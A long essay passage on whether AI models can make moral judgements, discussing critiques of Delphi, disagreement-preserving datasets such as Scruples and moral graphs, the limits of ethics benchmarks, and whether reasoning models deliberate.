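Developers could collect new labels every year so that the model's verdicts follow public opinion as it changes. This is a good reply to the complaint that a model captures only one moment's opinions, but it assumes that people will keep changing each other's minds. When the first few people in a town object to a custom, their labels barely alter the proportions, and a majority vote removes them altogether. If their objection spreads, it is because they argue with their neighbours. If the neighbours routinely asked the model instead, the next year's labels would partly record the model's earlier verdicts. Collecting new labels therefore works only while people continue to argue without the model's help.

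The claim that nobody can contest a model is too strong. People already contest decisions that involve software, and Talat and colleagues mention the European Union's data protection law, which lets citizens challenge some automated decisions that affect their rights. An institution could surround a moral judgement model with published norms, a right of appeal and a person to hear appeals. The main difficulty is that a verdict without reasons gives the person appealing very little to argue with.

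On a Carnegie Council podcast, Colin Allen recalled describing to Delphi a system that gives moral judgements to ordinary users online. He could easily get it to call such a project unacceptable. A colleague who said the same thing to Delphi's developers could have explained what was wrong with the project and how to fix it. Delphi's verdict came with no explanation, and it would have been odd for the developers to treat it as an objection.

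### Who answers for a verdict

An annotator who writes "it's wrong" can, in principle, defend her judgement or admit that she was careless. Talat and colleagues argue that training a model on such judgements removes this accountability. The model combines many annotators' judgements into verdicts on cases that none of them saw, and they can't control these verdicts and may not know about them. The verdicts sound like public opinion but are not the view of any particular person or company. The model can't take responsibility for them either, because it lacks agency. Talat and colleagues warn that the problem would get worse inside a larger autonomous system, where users might never see the moral prediction that led to a decision.

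A product may not need agency for someone to be accountable for it. Manufacturers, for example, take responsibility for car brakes. A law could likewise make the developer of a moral judgement model, or the hospital that uses one, answer for its verdicts. This would deal with compensation and blame, but it would be less help to someone who wanted to know why a verdict was right. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a speaker who makes a claim implicitly guarantees that she could give good reasons for it, and that her hearers are free to answer yes or no, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains. A brake manufacturer can fully explain why a brake failed, but a developer who releases a model's verdicts without endorsing them has declined in advance to give the guarantee Habermas describes.

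Talat and colleagues conclude that a moral judgement model is "unsafe at any accuracy", adapting the title of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars. If the danger comes from the lack of reasons, accountability and any way to appeal, then raising Delphi's accuracy from 92.8% to 100% would not reduce it. They prefer machines with safety features to machines that reason about morality. A seat belt prevents injuries without understanding ethics, and they see no need for software that helps people make decisions to understand it either.

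The seat belt comparison is helpful up to a point. Seat belt designers know in advance which harm they want to prevent and can recognise it when it happens. A hate speech filter has to sort sentences nobody has seen before, so any version of it will contain judgements about what is hateful, whether its developers get them from labels or write them as rules. When moderators can reverse a filter's mistakes, accuracy matters a great deal because a more accurate filter is safer. "Unsafe at any accuracy" is much more plausible as a warning against letting a model decide where Helen's father should live.

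### Does deliberation find what is right, or help to make it right?

Suppose that in January, before any of the arguments, an app had told Helen's family to move their father to the small home ten minutes away, which is the plan they reached in June. There are two views of what they would have lost by following the app.

On the *evidential* view, deliberation is a way of finding out what is right. The months of argument mattered because they revealed facts and considerations. If the app was reliable and the family had good reason to trust it, they would have lost little by using it instead of arguing, and they would have avoided the burning pan.

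On the *constitutive* view, deliberation is part of what makes the outcome right, or part of what it is to act well. In January Paul had not agreed to anything and nobody had asked their father. A move that Helen imposes on her father because of an app's output differs morally from one the family has worked out together, even if he ends up living in the same place. Helen's own act would also have been different, because she would have moved him without understanding what she owed him.

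Habermas provides the clearest statement of the constitutive view as it applies to moral norms. Immanuel Kant had proposed that a person test a rule of conduct by asking whether she could will everyone to follow it. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objects that Kant assumed each of us could carry out this test alone, by imagining ourselves in everybody else's position. In a society whose members understand themselves and the world in different ways, one person's imagination is not enough. He therefore replaces the private test with two principles about discussion:

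- (D) Only norms that could win the acceptance of everyone concerned, as participants in a practical discourse, can claim to be valid.
- (U) A norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values.

"Acceptance" here means agreement because of reasons, so a bargain that suits each side does not count, and neither would a poll. Habermas then compares moral claims with factual ones. When people agree after a good discussion that the ice is thin, their agreement indicates that the ice is thin but does not make it so. Agreement reached in the same way on a moral norm "makes a constructive contribution" to the norm's validity.

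The word "could" in both principles lets a defender of models argue that if a norm's validity depends on what people could accept, a good enough model might predict the result of a discussion that never takes place. Habermas would resist this, because he says that agreement depends on each person's own yes or no, which nobody else can supply, and that participants must be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others during the discussion. Anyone predicting the result would have to predict those revisions too. Even if the prediction were correct, the people concerned would be subject to a norm they had not helped to make.

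Habermas treats moral rightness as analogous to truth, but critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy complain that he never explains the analogy. His community of deliberation also includes everyone who can speak, act and make a relevant contribution. Helen's father, whose memory is failing, reacts differently each day to the idea of moving. If his acceptance helps to make a norm valid, it is unclear which day's answer counts. A realist would add that cruelty to him was wrong before anybody discussed it.

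### Deliberation as part of acting well

The American philosopher John Dewey was more interested in what deliberation does for the person who deliberates. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he describes it as a "dramatic rehearsal" in imagination of competing lines of action. It begins when habits and impulses block one another and the person cannot carry on. She imagines taking each course, noticing what she runs into and how she responds. The advantage of imagining an action is that she can take it back. She chooses when she finds a course that lets her act again.

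The choice can still be unreasonable. Sometimes one desire grows until it crowds out everything else, as Helen's longing for relief nearly did in April. Dewey calls a decision reasonable when the person has fairly considered each competing tendency and found a course that brings them together, often by changing them. If Helen decides this way, her choice may still turn out badly, but because she lacked information, not because she misused what she had. Reasonableness therefore depends on how she decides, so a verdict supplied from outside can't make her decision reasonable.

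Dewey also denies that deliberation is a calculation of future pleasures and pains. He compares a person deliberating to an actor in a play, and a person calculating to a clerk recording debits and credits. As she pictures each course, the person deliberating learns something about her own character from what she feels now. No decision is final, because it only settles a disposition that she will have to adapt as conditions change. If Helen's father falls ill in September, she will need what she learned between January and June, which the verdict "it's okay" does not include.

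She can still consult a model. Dewey thinks errors come from a lack of data, and learning that most people would be uneasy about a certain care home might be useful in her rehearsal. But his account gives her a reason not to end the rehearsal there.

Margaret Urban Walker locates morality between people rather than in one person's imagination. In *Moral Understandings* (revised edition 2007), she develops an "expressive-collaborative" model of morality. Nelson (1999), reviewing the book, summarises this model as a set of social practices, going on in real time, that help protect what people care about most. Much of what Paul and Anna argue about fits this description. They have to settle who pays, who sits up at night and who may use the word "betrayal". The judgement "It's okay to move him" settles none of these questions, and it could be correct while the family remained as divided as before.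 Walker doesn't think a practice is justified just because people follow it. She insists that they examine it critically, as Anna does when she asks about daughters and front rooms.

Even when a verdict is right whether or not anyone discusses it, a person who accepts it on trust may not understand it. She may be unable to explain it to someone who disagrees, or to tell whether it still holds when the facts change. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues draw a similar distinction in evaluating AI, between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model might imitate the look of moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which they call the facsimile problem.

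One objection is that people learn by imitation too. Children hear "that's unkind" many times before they can say what unkindness is. Allen, though a critic of Delphi, said on the Carnegie Council podcast that the idea of becoming ethical partly by learning from others' examples goes back to the ancient Greeks. So a model that learned from other people's verdicts may still have learned something about morality. But children also ask why, are told when they have misunderstood, and eventually tell their parents when they think they are being unkind. Label training covers only the imitation. Critics would need a further argument to show that no other kind of training could supply the rest.

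### Which objections depend on the constitutive view

Several of the critics' arguments work equally well for someone who thinks deliberation is only a way of finding things out.

| Objection | If deliberation is only evidence | Does it need the constitutive view? |
|---|---|---|
| The model mimics one population at one time | A limit on what its verdicts can show, which newer and wider labels reduce | No |
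| The average may carry a shared prejudice | Holds in full, because shared errors do not cancel | No, provided that majorities can be wrong |
| Norms form through dissent | Dissent corrects mistakes, so it matters as long as there may be some | Only to show that dissent would matter even with no mistakes to correct |
| Nobody can contest the verdict or answer for it | Appeal and accountability protect people from wrong verdicts | Only to show that people are owed reasons for a verdict that is right |

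In the slogan "unsafe at any accuracy", "accuracy" can mean agreement with held-out labels or giving the morally right verdict. On the first reading, the evidential view is enough to support the slogan, because a model can match every label and still reproduce a prejudice the labellers share. On the second, the slogan makes the much stronger claim that even a model that was always right would be unsafe to rely on. Only someone who thinks deliberation has value apart from the verdicts it reaches has reason to believe that.

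The constitutive view is most convincing for questions about how particular people should share burdens and live together, where their consent makes a moral difference, and least convincing for plain cruelty. Many people will reasonably hold it only for the first kind of question. In practice, the critics may not need it. Nobody can independently confirm that a model's moral verdicts are right, so even someone who values deliberation only as evidence has good reason to protect dissent and appeal, which are among the few ways to discover that a model is wrong.

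### Can a benchmark show that a system is ethical?

If nobody can confirm that moral verdicts are right, it is also hard to test whether a machine is ethical. A benchmark is a dataset together with a metric for scoring models on it. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical.

LaCroix and Luccioni begin with moral dilemmas, which researchers have often proposed as tests for models. In one famous pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in the second version, pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push the man. Philosophers use such pairs to bring out tensions between theories and intuitions, so the dilemmas have no right answer by design, and marking a model's response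 correct misuses them. They also discuss the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A carmaker whose software matched the players' answers could advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's, although the match would only show agreement with the players.

This argument rules out benchmarks made from dilemmas or averaged opinions, but it does not apply to questions that are not dilemmas, such as whether one may torture a cat for fun. LaCroix and Luccioni make a more general argument that covers these questions too. They argue that a benchmark needs a ground truth, and that a ground truth about ethics presupposes moral realism and some way of knowing the moral facts. Philosophers dispute whether moral facts exist, so AI researchers are not entitled to assume that they do.

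LaCroix and Luccioni anticipate the objection that a moral benchmark does not need moral facts, since a vision system can learn to tell unicorns from horses although unicorns do not exist. They reply that pictures of unicorns do exist and that people largely agree on what counts as one. Similarly, a researcher could benchmark knowledge of a society's conventions, but the score would measure those conventions, which vary from place to place, and should not be treated as a measure of ethics.

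The reply is fair, but the argument leaves out positions between realism and the view that there is nothing to get right. Habermas denies that moral statements correspond to facts in the way that descriptions do, but he still holds that norms can be valid or invalid. On his account, a benchmark could in principle record the norms that people had agreed on after proper discussion, though the obstacles are serious. The benchmark would be provisional, because he regards such agreement as fallible, and good discussions that include everyone concerned are rare.

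LaCroix and Luccioni's last argument applies even if moral realism is true. The world contains endlessly many situations, including rare ones that no dataset covers, and a mistake in a rare moral case may do far more harm than a lost game of chess. A high score therefore can't certify a system for all cases. But the argument doesn't show that the score measures nothing, since every test covers only a sample of cases. A driving test, for example, gives some evidence about how a person drives even though it can't include every road.

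Existing benchmarks also have more ordinary faults. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both professionally trained in philosophy, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the ETHICS dataset's three categories based on moral theories. Their labels disagreed with the crowdworkers' on 19% of the utilitarianism prompts, which ask which of two scenarios is more pleasant. They judged that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context. Another 18% of the deontology prompts required no ethical reasoning, only knowledge of what is physically impossible.

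The audit was small, with two relabellers and 300 prompts, and a disagreement about pleasantness is not a disagreement about right and wrong. Better writing and checking could fix many of these faults, but not the problem with the categories. The deontology prompts test whether a model can follow rules, but some utilitarians also want people to follow the rules that have the best consequences. A high score therefore wouldn't show which theory, if any, the model's answers reflect.

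Newer evaluations try to measure the parts of moral judgement that a verdict leaves out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) assess whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, attaches moral reasons to them, combines them into a coherent judgement and recognises when it needs more information. That last skill would have helped anyone judging Helen's case from a phrase. They compare the models with ethicists, so a sceptic can still ask why the ethicists' answers should be the standard. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids that question by using no human baseline. It adds morally irrelevant noise to cases and checks whether the model still picks out the same considerations. Across eight models, the noise changed how many features they listed but had little effect on the moral content. This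 is encouraging evidence of stability, but a stable model could still overlook the same consideration every time.

Comparing reasons also has problems. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) adapts ETHICS to compare people's and models' stated grounds as well as their labels, but warns that a model's stated grounds may not have caused its answer. According to the position paper *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026), Snoswell and colleagues found that evaluations of models' justifications usually rely on surface checks or subjective ratings and do not test whether the reasoning supports the decision. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Haas and colleagues' point that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one of its own. A test might then measure whichever perspective the test's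 wording elicited.

Taken literally, the impossibility claim is too strong. Researchers can measure particular moral skills against an openly stated standard, and Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin accept that ethical benchmarks make sense relative to stated values and contexts. But no existing score can support the unqualified statement that a system is ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni want researchers to talk about values instead, because that raises the question of whose values they are. This is more honest, but their point about rare situations applies just as much to testing whether a system follows a particular group's values. Someone also still has to decide which values a system ought to follow, which LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge is difficult normative work.

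## The case for recording disagreement, reasons and changes of mind

Some researchers agree with Talat and colleagues that a single label loses much of what matters in a moral judgement, but they collect better data rather than give up the task. A few of them also worked on Delphi. The simplest proposal keeps every annotator's verdict. Others add people's reasons, the facts that verdicts depend on, and how people change their minds.

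### Keeping the minority's labels

An early version of Delphi responded to the input "aborting a baby" with "it's murder", while version 1.0.4 responded with "it's acceptable". *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) compares these answers with a 2021 Pew Research poll in which 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal. The poll asked about legality rather than morality, but neither of Delphi's answers shows that Americans are divided over abortion.

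Fraser and colleagues also gave Delphi standard psychological questionnaires, reworded to suit its input. Its answers ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, much as young, liberal, highly educated Westerners do. The Norm Bank was meant to contain diverse judgements, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that averaging them removed the diversity.

Suppose 100 annotators judge the phrase "moving my father into a care home", and 60 write "it's wrong" while 40 write "it's okay". A majority vote discards the 40 "it's okay" labels, whereas training on all 100 labels favours predicting "it's wrong" with probability 0.6.

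*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) introduced a dataset for predicting such splits. It contains 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong, along with 626,714 votes from commenters. Commenters can vote that the poster is wrong, the other person is wrong, everyone is wrong, nobody is wrong, or more information is needed. In one story, the poster closes the door on an insurance salesman before he can speak, and all seven voters put the salesman in the wrong. The poster's friend thought closing the door was rude, but his opinion appears only in the story and isn't counted as a vote.

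The median story has eight votes, too few to measure a split precisely. If 60% of the forum would call an author wrong, the share among eight voters has a standard error of about 17 percentage points.

A predicted probability of 0.6 is also ambiguous. It can reflect high certainty that people divide 60 to 40, or little certainty about how they divide. To distinguish these cases, Lourie and colleagues had some of their models output a positive number for each verdict. Together, the numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible splits. The predicted share for a verdict is its number divided by the total, and a larger total means more certainty. With two verdicts, outputs of 6 and 4 predict a 60% share for the first, give or take about 15 percentage points, while outputs of 60 and 40 predict the same share, give or take about 5.

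Lourie and colleagues compared models by cross-entropy loss. Spreading probability evenly over the five answers gives a loss of 1.61. They estimated that even a perfect predictor would have a loss of about 0.74 on their validation stories, because people disagree. RoBERTa scored 1.043 when they trained it on majority votes and 1.027 when they trained it on the proportions of votes. Treating every vote as a separate training example did slightly worse than using majority votes, at 1.045, probably because some stories have thousands more votes than others. Keeping the minority's votes helped a little when the model was trained on proportions, but its loss was still 0.29 above the estimate for a perfect predictor. The gap was much smaller for short pairs of actions, so long stories seem to have been the main difficulty for these 2020 models. Language models have improved so much since then that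 the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

*Scruples* discards most of the forum deliberation that took place around its labels. It counts only comments that reply directly to a post, partly to keep the votes independent, and it recovers each post's original wording, because people edit their posts in response to comments. Both steps make sense for predicting first reactions, but they remove the replies to other comments and the edits, where people answer each other and sometimes change position.

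A further step is to model each annotator separately. Fraser and colleagues point to work by Davani and colleagues (2022) that uses multitask learning, in which one model learns several related tasks together. Here the tasks can be to predict the labels of different annotators. This keeps minority views, and it also avoids a less obvious fault of majority voting, which can turn consistent people into an inconsistent dataset. Imagine three annotators who know about Helen's promise:

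| | The promise still binds her | The move would break it | The move is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three annotators has a coherent view, but the majority labels imply that Helen may break a binding promise, which none of them believes. Delphi's answers were also inconsistent, rejecting both the claim that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to society's traditions and the claim that such an action "may be wrong". Fraser and colleagues attribute this contradiction to Delphi's sensitivity to wording, so averaging is not the only cause of inconsistency.

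### Filling in the facts

People may split 60/40 on a judgement because they picture different situations, not because they have different values. Some of the 60% may picture a healthy father who wants to stay at home, while some of the 40% picture a man who leaves pans burning on the stove.

In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate questions about missing facts. For "offering someone a cup of coffee", it is much more useful to ask who was offered the coffee than when, since most people would approve of giving coffee to a colleague but disapprove of giving it to a toddler.

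The question model first learned from about 33,000 questions that crowdworkers had written, five for each situation. Reinforcement learning then improved it without further human scoring. After the model proposes a question, a second model invents two answers, one that should strengthen the usual verdict and one that should weaken it. The program merges each answer with the original description and passes both versions to Delphi, which returns probabilities for "bad", "ok" and "good". If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

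½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting M when the true probabilities are P or Q. The reward is zero if Delphi gives the same probabilities after either answer. If it gives "bad" 90% and "good" 10% after one answer, and the reverse after the other, the reward is 0.37 out of a possible 0.69. In tests on 500 situations, crowdworkers rated ClarifyDelphi's questions relevant and informative more often than those of the alternatives.

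This partly answers the complaint that someone has to decide which facts belong in a description. But Delphi's verdicts determine which questions earn a reward. If Delphi gives the same verdict whichever child does the caring, training won't reward the model for asking Anna's question about daughters.

*NormBank* (2023) ties norms from the start to details of the situation, such as the setting and people's roles. Adding a detail can overturn a norm. Human evaluators confirmed that models trained on it could reliably draw new inferences of the same kind. But the resource includes no data on how norms change over the long term or how quickly its entries become unreliable.

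### Two communities with the same labels

Better descriptions can remove disagreements that come from people imagining different facts, but they can't show what people will think after they have talked. In each of two invented towns, Millbrook and Thornley, 100 people judge the same detailed description of a father's move into a care home, and 60 call the move wrong while 40 call it okay. After a month of discussion in both towns, the split in Millbrook is 30 wrong and 70 okay, while in Thornley it is still 60 and 40.

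A model that has only the description and the first labels receives identical input for both towns, so it must make the same prediction for both, and at least one prediction will be wrong. More parameters or longer training can't help, because the information that distinguishes the towns is missing from the input.

If the model keeps predicting 0.6 for "it's wrong", it is exactly right in Thornley. In Millbrook, its average loss per label exceeds the lowest possible loss by

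0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.18 nats

A nat is the unit of loss when the calculation uses natural logarithms. For scale, 0.18 nats is nearly two-thirds of the gap between RoBERTa and a perfect predictor on the *Scruples* stories. Predicting 0.45 for both towns would reduce the extra loss averaged across the two from about 0.09 to 0.05 nats, but the prediction would be wrong in both.

Suppose the researchers had also asked people to explain their first labels:

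| Question | Millbrook | Thornley |
|---|---|---|
| Why do the 60 think it's wrong? | 35 say that families can't visit freely | 50 say that children must provide the care themselves |
| What would change their minds? | For most of the 35, open visiting hours | For most of the 50, nothing they can think of |
| What do the 40 know about the local home? | Several visit relatives there at any hour | Several visit relatives there at any hour |

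Now the model has different inputs for the two towns and could learn to predict more change in Millbrook. That forecast would have some basis, but it could still be wrong, because the people who visit the home might never mention it and the 50 in Thornley might be mistaken about what would persuade them. A label-only dataset would also record Millbrook's change the same way if a care company had bullied residents into it.

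### From labels to reasons

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about preferences, the rankings of options that economists and AI developers often use to represent what people want. A person who puts career before relationships gives the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Rankings also make the abolition of slavery look like an arbitrary change in taste, since they contain nothing that could justify one change over another. Moral labels also leave out the reasons for a judgement and for any change in it.

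A developer could store people's reasons as free text. Edelman and colleagues object that this text may contain a slogan such as "Family Values", which can express loyalty to a political side or stand for a detailed view about children's welfare. They propose "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values are right. For example, a model might require that a value matter to someone for its own sake, or that people have used it to justify real decisions.

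A thick model should also distinguish changes of values that a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by outside pressure or manipulation. Edelman and colleagues suggest looking at how the new value relates to the old one, for example whether it corrects an error or omission, or resolves a conflict between two earlier values. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, and use that to judge when each matters more. In their own comparison of approaches, they list thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

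*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) represents reasons differently, as a distribution over ethical theories. Each case receives three scores that add up to 1, one each for consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes), virtue ethics (which focuses on character) and deontology (which focuses on duties). Someone might withhold information to prevent harm, to obey an institution's rules or to protect a vulnerable person, and the scores can distinguish these reasons even though the verdict is the same.

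Aijaz and colleagues divided the three theories into 15 narrower ones, such as act utilitarianism and care ethics, and assembled 30 cases for each. Their classifier picked the correct narrow theory 88.89% of the time. Without the theory scores and the measures derived from them, accuracy was 85.56%. All the published accuracies match whole numbers of cases out of 90, which suggests the test set had 90 cases. If so, the scores and derived measures helped the classifier get about three more cases right.

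The theory scores came from a language model, DeepSeek V3, which Aijaz and colleagues chose because its scores agreed best with human annotators. They treated those scores as the true values. They also sharpened the classifier's probabilities with an adjustable setting, which reduced entropy, a measure of spread, from 1.66 to 0.61. How divided a case appears therefore depends partly on that setting, and the spread doesn't estimate how any group of people would divide. The theories also don't help much with Helen's change of mind. She was thinking about a duty to her father in both January and June, but her idea of that duty changed.

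### Building and reading a moral graph

A moral graph is meant to record that kind of change. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object to averaging values because people's values improve as they learn what matters to them, and an average discards what the people who have learned most could teach the others. They built their graph with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation, in four steps:

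1. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked the participant what to pay attention to in answering, and followed up slogans by asking about choices the participant had made.
2. The chatbot turned the answers into a "values card", with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. The list leaves out purely practical considerations. For a dinner with an old friend, it matters that the restaurant is open, but only the wish for an intimate conversation would go on the card.
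3. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three of these stories and said whether the person had become wiser.
4. If a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the wiser one, with a note of the context in which it applied.

Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, for instance because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one. Helen's change in June fits this definition well. She could draw an arrow from "keep Dad in his own home" to "give Dad my attention", because attention was a large part of what she had wanted the home to provide.

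To find the value that the arrows favour most in a given context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm originally developed to rank web pages by the links between them. Suppose value A improves on value B, and value D improves on A, so that one arrow runs from B to A and another from A to D. Counting arrows would put A and D level, with one each. PageRank ranks D first because it passes on some of the credit that A received from B. With its usual settings, D scores 0.47, A 0.34 and B 0.18.

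The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people answered, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the graph can find relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance, though it is only one value on one question. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value had a fair place in the graph.

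But the arrows record approval of fictional changes of mind, which GPT-4 wrote to look like plausible gains in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by giving other participants equally persuasive stories that run in the opposite direction. If a majority approved those too, the arrows would mostly measure how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

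Majority voting also returns in the fourth step. An arrow that 60% of participants support looks the same as one that everyone supports, unless the reader checks the votes. About 4% of the time, the researchers found no value to reconcile a conflict. They left these conflicts out of the graph and would let the model use its discretion. The method also has no way to handle loops of arrows, in which each value is wiser than the one before it. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small loop and ignored its arrows. They suggest voting or separate personalised models for such cases. Their sample was entirely American, and in 2024 they had not finished training a model on a moral graph.

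### What should a machine do with a 70/30 split?

Fraser and colleagues doubt that a better description of people's morals would tell a machine how to act. They ask what a machine should do with the information that 70% of annotators think an act is right and 30% think it is wrong. They also point to the Moral Machine game, where most players preferred a self-driving car to hit overweight people rather than athletes. Even if a model could predict this preference perfectly, it would still be wrong to program the preference into a car.

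One reply is that the split was never meant to settle the matter. Lourie and colleagues distinguish deciding which norms to build into a system from enabling it to anticipate the norms of the people around it, and work only on the second. An assistant that expects a joke to offend 30% of a user's colleagues can warn the user without taking sides. This works as long as the output remains a forecast, but Vida and colleagues fault both *Scruples* and Delphi for slipping from description into judgement.

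Another reply is that a machine can use a split in the labels to decide when to stop and ask. Aijaz and colleagues suggest sending cases to people when the model's uncertainty passes some threshold. This is sensible, but someone has to set the threshold. Suppose an act brings a benefit B if it is right and does harm H if it is wrong. A machine that treated 70% agreement as a 70% chance of being right would act whenever 0.7B is greater than 0.3H, or when the harm is less than about 2.3 times the benefit. The labels don't provide B or H, and they give no reason to think that 70% agreement makes an act 70% likely to be right.

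Klingefjord and colleagues would have the machine follow the wisest relevant value in the moral graph instead of the split. This is the strongest reply, because it gives the machine a reason for acting that people can read and dispute. Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord worked on both the graph and the later paper on thick models, which explains more fully why one value might improve on another. But using the graph still means accepting much of what Fraser and colleagues say, because the definition of "wiser", the majority rule for arrows and the use of PageRank are all choices about how people's views should guide action, and the researchers made them before anyone took part.

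### Do past changes of mind predict the next one?

Records of past changes in moral opinion might help a model predict later ones. Researchers could test this by collecting labels and reasons from many communities on three dates, fitting a model to the changes between the first two, and using it to predict the labels on the third. To be useful, the model would have to beat two simple rules: that nothing will change, and that the last change will continue at the same pace. Klingefjord and colleagues' trial can't answer the question because it collected people's views in one session, with a median length of 15 minutes, and asked about fictional changes.

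We have some reason to expect modest success, because people in similar situations often learn similar things. Helen's own record would have been a poor guide, since her verdict kept reversing, but records from other people who had cared for a parent after making a promise might have been better. If many of them had come to care less about the house and more about time with their parent, a model could reasonably have predicted that Helen had a good chance of doing the same.

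Such records could also mislead. If today's participants decide which past changes in moral views count as gains in wisdom, the data will make moral history look like steady progress towards today's views. Some changes also have no precedent in the data because they follow something new, such as a drug that slows memory loss.

Predicting how someone will change her mind, and not just whether she will, raises a further difficulty. To predict in January what Helen would think in June, a model would have had to work out her later idea of what she owed her father. It could then have shown her that idea straight away, and she could have argued about it with Paul and Anna. The family would have had a new reason to consider, and whether it was a good reason would have mattered more than whether Helen was going to think of it anyway.

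## The case that reasoning language models can deliberate

A model could now plausibly offer Helen a new idea about her promise. If she describes her situation to a general language model such as the one behind ChatGPT, it will write several paragraphs about the promise, the burning pan, her exhaustion and her father's wishes before recommending anything. If she objects that the answer ignores Paul, the model will usually revise it. Delphi returned only a class and a short phrase, and could not revise its answer in response to an objection.

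Developers also train these models differently. They first train a general language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text containing arguments, confessions and advice as well as verdicts. They then adjust it with example answers and people's ratings. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these steps alone made "at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning a solved problem". For reasoning models, developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems. The model learns to write a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers.

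The boldest claim for such models is that they reproduce the reasoning that leads people to a verdict as well as the verdict. Delphi goes straight from a description s to a probability for each judgement j. A reasoning model first writes a trace r, and then predicts the judgement from the description and the trace together:

p(j | s) = Σᵣ p(r | s) p(j | s, r)

Suppose a model judges Helen's move. In 60% of runs its trace is mostly about the promise, and it then answers "it's wrong" 90% of the time. In the other 40% the trace is mostly about safety, and it answers "it's wrong" 20% of the time. Overall it answers "it's wrong" in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of runs. A second model writes the same traces but answers "it's wrong" 62% of the time after either one, so its reasoning doesn't affect its answer. Both models score the same on held-out labels, and only evidence about the traces and their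 effects can distinguish them.

### Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to grade the reasoning traces themselves. They assembled 1,000 dilemmas, averaging 195 words each. In some, a person wants advice, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, the model is an agent that must act, such as a research assistant that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

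For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. The 23,018 criteria carry weights from +3, for a point that is critically important, to −3, for one that would badly damage the reasoning. Another language model then read each trace and decided which criteria it met. Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025 on half of the dilemmas, with these average results:

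| What the criteria ask of a trace | Share of all criteria | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Set out the reasoning clearly | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Explain how the considerations bear on each other | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Help the person see the options and their implications | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Avoid illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

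The models did best at avoiding harmful advice, which developers train for heavily, and worst at relating considerations to each other. In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who lean on a tutor may think less for themselves and so play worse in tournaments. Helen also found relating considerations the hardest part of deliberation. She knew about the promise and the stove by March, but it took her until June to work out what one meant for the other.

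The scores correlated only weakly with the same models' results in mathematics, programming or general reasoning (between −0.25 and 0.22). A model that reasons well about problems with checkable answers therefore may not reason well about moral questions, such as whether to keep a promise.

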